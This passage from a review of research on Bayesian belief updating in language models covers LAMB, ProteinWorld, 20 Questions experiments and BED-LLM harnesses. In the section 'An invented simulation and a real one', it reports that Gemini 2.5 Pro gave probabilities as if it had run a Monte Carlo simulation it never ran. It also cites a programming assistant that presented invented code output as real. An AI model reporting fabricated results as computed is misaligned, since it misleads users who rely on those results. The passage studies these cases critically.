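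2. It updates c using the action and its outcome, and updates each δᵢ using its prediction score as well.
3. It computes new weights from the updated vectors, with wᵢ ∝ exp(g(c, δᵢ)), where g is a learned scoring function.
4. It converts the vectors into 12 tokens and places them before the current observation, and the language model then chooses an action.

The first step computes the evidence that Bayes' rule uses. Bayes' rule would then add this evidence to the logarithm of the old weight, but LAMB learns how to set the new weight, so the result need not equal the posterior.

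Separate hypotheses help when facts depend on each other. Suppose a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, with equal probability. A system that predicts each location independently gives a 25% chance that the mug is in both places and a 25% chance that it is in neither. Two hypotheses, one for each location, avoid both errors. To encourage separate hypotheses, Ding and colleagues trained LAMB to imitate expert actions, predict the outcomes of actions, and predict hidden facts that the simulator supplies only during training.

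LAMB is built on Qwen3-8B and was tested in four environments. The table compares it with the same base model fine-tuned to read the full history, the best of the other specially trained systems, and Gemini 3 Flash, which was not trained on these tasks. Scores are success rates for the first two environments and progress for the last two.

| Environment | Qwen3-8B with full history | Best other trained system | LAMB | Gemini 3 Flash |
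|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 40.5% | 61.5% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| BabyAI (grid worlds) | 81.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Crafter (survival game) | 6.8% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 50.9% |

These scores don't show how much the multiple hypotheses contribute. Removing the eight δ vectors and retraining lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.5% to 86.0%, but with 200 tasks, that gap is only about twice its standard error. Replacing the whole structure with 12 ordinary learned tokens lowered success to 46.5%, but those tokens make a poor baseline because they harmed the agent, which reached 80.0% with no belief tokens.

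Ding and colleagues also checked whether the eight vectors had become copies of each other by feeding each one separately to the language model and comparing the ten most probable output tokens. At the final layer, two vectors shared about three of these ten tokens on average. The vectors therefore differ, but this does not show that they represent different valid hypotheses or that their weights are accurate. The paper does not compare LAMB's beliefs with an exact posterior.

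### Open hypothesis spaces, larger models and collapse

The flight task has a complete list of 624 users, and LAMB learned from simulators that could supply the hidden facts. A game of 20 Questions about any animal has no complete list and no such simulator. The shopping task comes closest to an open hypothesis space, but Qiu and colleagues measured only whether the model recommended the right product. A model can recommend the right products while missing many preferences that fit the user's choices.

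All the fine-tuned models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or those trained to reason in writing. Filbry and colleagues found inaccurate updates across model families and release years when reasoning was off, so models still have room to improve in that setting.

None of the three studies tested whether training prevents hypothesis collapse. Qiu and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of zero, so they scored only the top choice. Bayesian teaching could make samples less varied. In the example with 100 remaining users, the training text would always recommend flight 1, so the model would minimize its log loss by giving that flight all the probability. If it were trained on true answers, it would minimize its loss by matching the 50/30/20 split, which repeated samples should reproduce. In practice,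 the two trained Gemma models were about equally decisive, so this difference may be small.

A more direct approach would be to draw each training answer at random from the exact posterior. A model that learned this well would name each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

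## Do reasoning and code execution make external filtering unnecessary?

Filtering and weighting use outside software to track hypotheses and their probabilities, on the assumption that a language model updates unreliably. In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested whether newer models still need this help. They let the models reason in writing before answering and gave one model a tool for running code. They conclude that harnesses (external belief-updating systems such as BED-LLM) may no longer be necessary. The evidence is strong when the prompt supplies every hypothesis and probability, but weaker for open-ended tasks such as 20 Questions.

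### ProteinWorld and two Bayesian references

In ProteinWorld, a model has to identify a protein by running experiments on it. Each world has eight invented protein classes, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each attribute in each class, and how each experiment's result depends on the attributes. Every world has new names and numbers, so a model cannot rely on memorised facts. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and ran each one eight times, once with each class as the true one, for a total of 40 runs.

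In the simple worlds, the attributes follow independent normal distributions and each experiment reveals one of them exactly, so a short formula gives the likelihood. In the hard worlds, the attributes depend on each other in non-linear ways, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The likelihood is then an average over all possible sets of attributes a:

p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | a) p(a | θ) da

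This integral has no exact formula, but a computer can approximate it by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws many sets of attributes from the class, computes the probability of the observed result for each set, and averages these probabilities.

The study also used 20 Questions, with 40 of the 100 animals from the original BED-LLM tests. In both environments, it compared the language models with two Bayesian references. The passive reference applies Bayes' rule to the evidence that the language model collected, which isolates errors in updating. The active reference also chooses its own experiments or questions. If it ends up assigning more probability to the true answer than the language model, the difference measures the total effect of the model's faulty beliefs, including the effect of the poor experiments or questions they led to.

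### Updates without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues tested five open models with reasoning off: Phi-4, Qwen-2.5-32B, Qwen-3.6-35B and two Gemma 4 models. All five diverged substantially from the passive reference after only a few observations, in both 20 Questions and the simple version of ProteinWorld. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the active reference did. The weaker models' success in 20 Questions fell almost to zero.

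In ProteinWorld, the newer models often picked the right class but gave it the wrong probability. The small problem from the first section, which had four classes, shows how. One experiment measured an attribute at −1.466, and every class had the same prior probability. The density in the table is the likelihood from the normal distribution:

density = exp(−(y − mean)² / (2 × variance)) / √(2π × variance)

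| Protein | Mean | Variance | Density at −1.466 | Correct posterior | Gemma-4-31B, no reasoning | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.784 | 0.430 | 0.354 | 0.967 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.943 | 0.808 | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.357 | 0.033 |
| Cryovitin | −0.122 | 0.016 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Thalassogen | 1.227 | 0.209 | almost 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

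Gemma correctly ruled out Cryovitin even without reasoning. This requires taking some account of variance, because Cryovitin's mean is closer to the measurement than Nebulase's. But the measurement favours Xylocorein over Nebulase by about 29 to 1, and Gemma's answer implied odds of only 1.8 to 1.

These failures may not apply to the strongest current models. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol weighted listed coin flips almost correctly with reasoning off, although counting flips is much easier than multiplying normal densities. The seven models that Samanta and colleagues tested had no reasoning mode, so we can't tell from their errors which ones reasoning can correct.

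### Exact posteriors with reasoning

Three of the five models have a reasoning mode, and turning it on nearly eliminated the errors in the simple worlds. Their divergence from the passive reference stayed close to zero no matter how many experiments they ran, and Gemma-4-31B matched the active reference throughout. In the four-class example, Gemma copied the means and variances from the prompt, calculated the density for each protein, applied Bayes' rule and checked that the probabilities added up to one.

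Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. Some models also reached their reasoning-token limit before rescaling the probabilities. Every model that Filbry and colleagues inspected kept rechecking a correct answer for thousands of tokens unless interrupted.

The improvement in 20 Questions was smaller, but reasoning still brought all three models closer to both references, and Gemma-4-31B's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This result is harder to interpret than ProteinWorld's. The reference used the model's own likelihoods and an equal prior for every animal, so the comparison tests only self-consistency.

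The model's posterior and the reference also come from slightly different questions. For the posterior, the software asked the model for the probability that each animal fitted all the answers so far, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. For the reference, it multiplied the model's probabilities for the individual answers, then rescaled the results. Suppose the model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.99 for a zebra and 0.90 for a giraffe. Multiplying and rescaling gives the zebra 0.72 and the giraffe 0.28. But if asked whether each animal fits all ten answers, the model might reasonably give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, which rescale to 0.51 and 0.49. Some of the measured divergence may therefore come from the wording of the question.

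This part of the study also kept an external filter, software that removed any animal with a score below 0.2 from the working list. The divergence included only animals on the list, so it could not detect missing ones. ProteinWorld avoids this problem by listing every class in the prompt, but that also means it cannot show whether reasoning prevents hypothesis collapse.

### An invented simulation and a real one

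Reasoning alone was not enough in the hard worlds, where Filbry and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model set up the problem correctly, recognised that the integral had no exact solution and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It had no tool for running code, but the summary of its reasoning describes drawing samples and ends with "Let's get the numbers and calculate." The model then gave probabilities without having run a simulation.

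The table shows a four-class example with two experimental results and equal prior probabilities. In one version, the researchers told the model to reason about the distributions instead of simulating. The last row is the KL divergence from the correct posterior, calculated from the probabilities in the table with the study's floor of one in a million.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Invented simulation | Told not to simulate | With code |
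|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.07 | 4.89 | 0.001 |

The invented simulation gave a protein 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261. Gemma-4-31B instead identified that it could not run code and went straight to a rough numerical approximation.

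Programming assistants also invent results. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a chat in which a user asked for the output of some code, and the model gave a plausible output as if it had run the code. Such a guess may well be right for short programs like those in Python lessons, but the model has no similar examples to draw on for a simulation of newly invented proteins.

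Telling Gemini not to simulate stopped the invention but produced a different error. The model ruled out Luminase and Somatoplexin because it reasoned that the second result required a positive value of one attribute, and both proteins almost always have negative values. Its bigger mistake was to treat the result as impossible when the attribute is negative, since it still occurs about 10% of the time for Luminase and 17% for Somatoplexin. Filbry and colleagues say that the model ignored the chance of a positive value, but that chance is below 0.2% for both proteins in their example. The two results together were more probable under Somatoplexin, which the model ruled out, than under Glycorectin, which it gave a probability of 0.454.

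Which of these two answers is worse depends on the measure. KL divergence heavily penalises the two zeros, but total variation distance is lower for the second answer (0.42) than for the invented simulation (0.59). The zeros would do more damage in a longer investigation, because later evidence cannot undo them.

Given a Python tool, Gemini wrote and ran the simulation it had described. Its program drew a million sets of attributes for each protein, calculated the probability of both results for each set, averaged these probabilities, and rescaled the averages to add up to one. Across all the hard worlds, this brought both the divergence and the gap to the active reference close to zero.

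The small differences that remain may not all be errors by the model. Filbry and colleagues attribute them to sampling noise, but with this many samples the noise should be well below the largest difference in the table, 0.014. The program also uses a different method from the reference. It multiplies the probabilities of the two results for each simulated protein and then averages the products, whereas the reference averages each result's probability first and then multiplies the averages. Suppose half of a class's proteins give each result with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The program would get (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, while the reference would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The program's method is right if both experiments measure the same protein, as the prompt implies.

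Code execution also leaves the calculation outside the model. The Python program computes a likelihood for every hypothesis and rescales the results, much as a particle method does. But the model writes the program for the problem at hand, so researchers no longer have to design the update in advance.

### BED-LLM against a reasoning prompt

To test whether a harness still helps, Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and ran it on 20 Questions with the three reasoning models. A single prompt to the same models, with reasoning on, did as well as BED-LLM throughout the game and better in parts. In the original tests by Choudhury and colleagues, BED-LLM clearly beat direct prompting of older models.

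Filbry and colleagues call the new baseline naive, but its prompt contains most of BED-LLM's procedure.

| Step | BED-LLM | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| List candidates | The software keeps a list and refills it when it falls below 15 | The model lists up to 10 animals in its reasoning |
| Check them against the answers | The model judges each animal and answer separately, and the software rejects misfits | The prompt tells the model to list only animals that fit every answer |
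| Choose a question | The software computes the expected information gain of 15 questions | The model calculates it for up to 10 questions |
| Make a guess | The software guesses when one animal is left | The model guesses the likeliest animal when it can think of three or fewer |

The filtering has therefore moved from the software into the model's reasoning. This is still useful, because one prompt is much easier to build and change than a harness. But it does not show that the models would filter well without instructions. A fairer test would have been to ask the same models only for a good next question.

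Choudhury and colleagues had tried something similar with their six older models, asking each to write down, before every question, what it had established and what it still needed to know. This raised the average success rate from 30% to 40%, while BED-LLM reached 71%. The newer result could come from better models, their training in reasoning or the more detailed instructions, and the re-test does not separate these causes.

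Success in the game is also a weak measure of the model's beliefs. Twelve even splits can distinguish 4,096 animals, so a player with 20 questions can still win after several bad ones. Suppose five animals are equally likely and ten questions remain. A model that is 90% sure of one animal can guess all five in turn and still win, although its confidence should have been 20%. The model returns only a question, so it gives no posterior to check.

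The re-test may also have been too small to detect a modest difference. With 40 animals, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The re-test also left out the strongest public models, which might do better with the prompt alone, and harnesses that plan several questions ahead, as *CA-BED* does.

### Conflicting results from smaller models

Reasoning does not always help a model play. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Gemma-4-E4B on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. Turning reasoning on lowered its success rate in all four categories. BED-LLM did only slightly better than Gemma with reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than Gemma without reasoning.

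Hartmann and colleagues also found that BED-LLM's benefit varies. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it did well on plants but substantially worse than plain prompting on animals. BED-LLM had helped even the 8-billion-parameter model in Choudhury and colleagues' tests, so model size alone cannot explain the conflicting results. Differences between the implementations may also matter. A harness depends on its model to suggest good hypotheses and judge answers correctly, and Kriz and colleagues suspect that this dependence limited BED-LLM in their tests.

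Both groups found that training could replace much of the work done during a game. Kriz and colleagues had GPT-5 estimate how probable each answer was for each of 200 animals. Software multiplied these probabilities to get a posterior over the list, then rewarded Gemma for reasoning that led to informative questions. The trained model had the best success rate in all four categories, despite training only on animals. It took 39 seconds per game, while BED-LLM took about 40 minutes. Hartmann and colleagues' trained models cost over 25 times less to run than BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the success rate of their 7-billion-parameter model, but their 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

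These methods do the external Bayesian calculation during training, and its flaws can carry over into the model. Kriz and colleagues trained one version with a list of only mammals. On that list, asking whether the animal is a mammal provides no information, so training never rewarded the question. This model did worse than the untrained one when the hidden animal was not a mammal.

### Where an explicit belief state still helps

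Filbry and colleagues propose lighter harnesses that still keep explicit beliefs. The model updates the beliefs using reasoning and tools, and the system records the current ones. One reason to keep this record is that models often give conflicting probabilities in separate chats, and a stored belief gives every new chat the same starting point.

An explicit belief can also remove irrelevant differences between histories. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that a language model reading the raw history will generally act differently on two histories that lead to the same posterior. For example, a model that reads a record of coin flips may respond to their order, which it cannot do if it receives only the posterior.

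Written beliefs are also easier for people to inspect. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) records a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against an event, and the questions to investigate next. A reader can see the evidence given for a forecast, but the model may not act on what it has written. *ABBEL* (2025) ties actions more closely to the written belief by using two separate calls. The first updates the belief, and the second chooses an action from it without access to the full history.

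Replacing the history with a short belief also saves computation. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 500 tokens, rereading the whole history at every step means processing about 2.5 million tokens. Reading a 1,000-token belief and only the latest 500 tokens at each step reduces that to 150,000. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) keeps such a belief as a list of short claims, each labelled with a degree of certainty. The forecasting system saves less because it adds each new belief to the full history, but it can still recover details that a short summary would have lost.

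A stored belief must contain everything that later evidence depends on. In ProteinWorld's simple worlds, eight class probabilities are enough as long as each experiment reveals a new attribute. An ordinary program can then update them with one multiplication per class and a rescaling, instead of thousands of tokens of reasoning. In the hard worlds, an earlier result also carries information about the protein's hidden attributes, which affect the next result. The system would have to store beliefs about those attributes too, for example as weighted particles, or keep the full history and rerun the simulation after each experiment.
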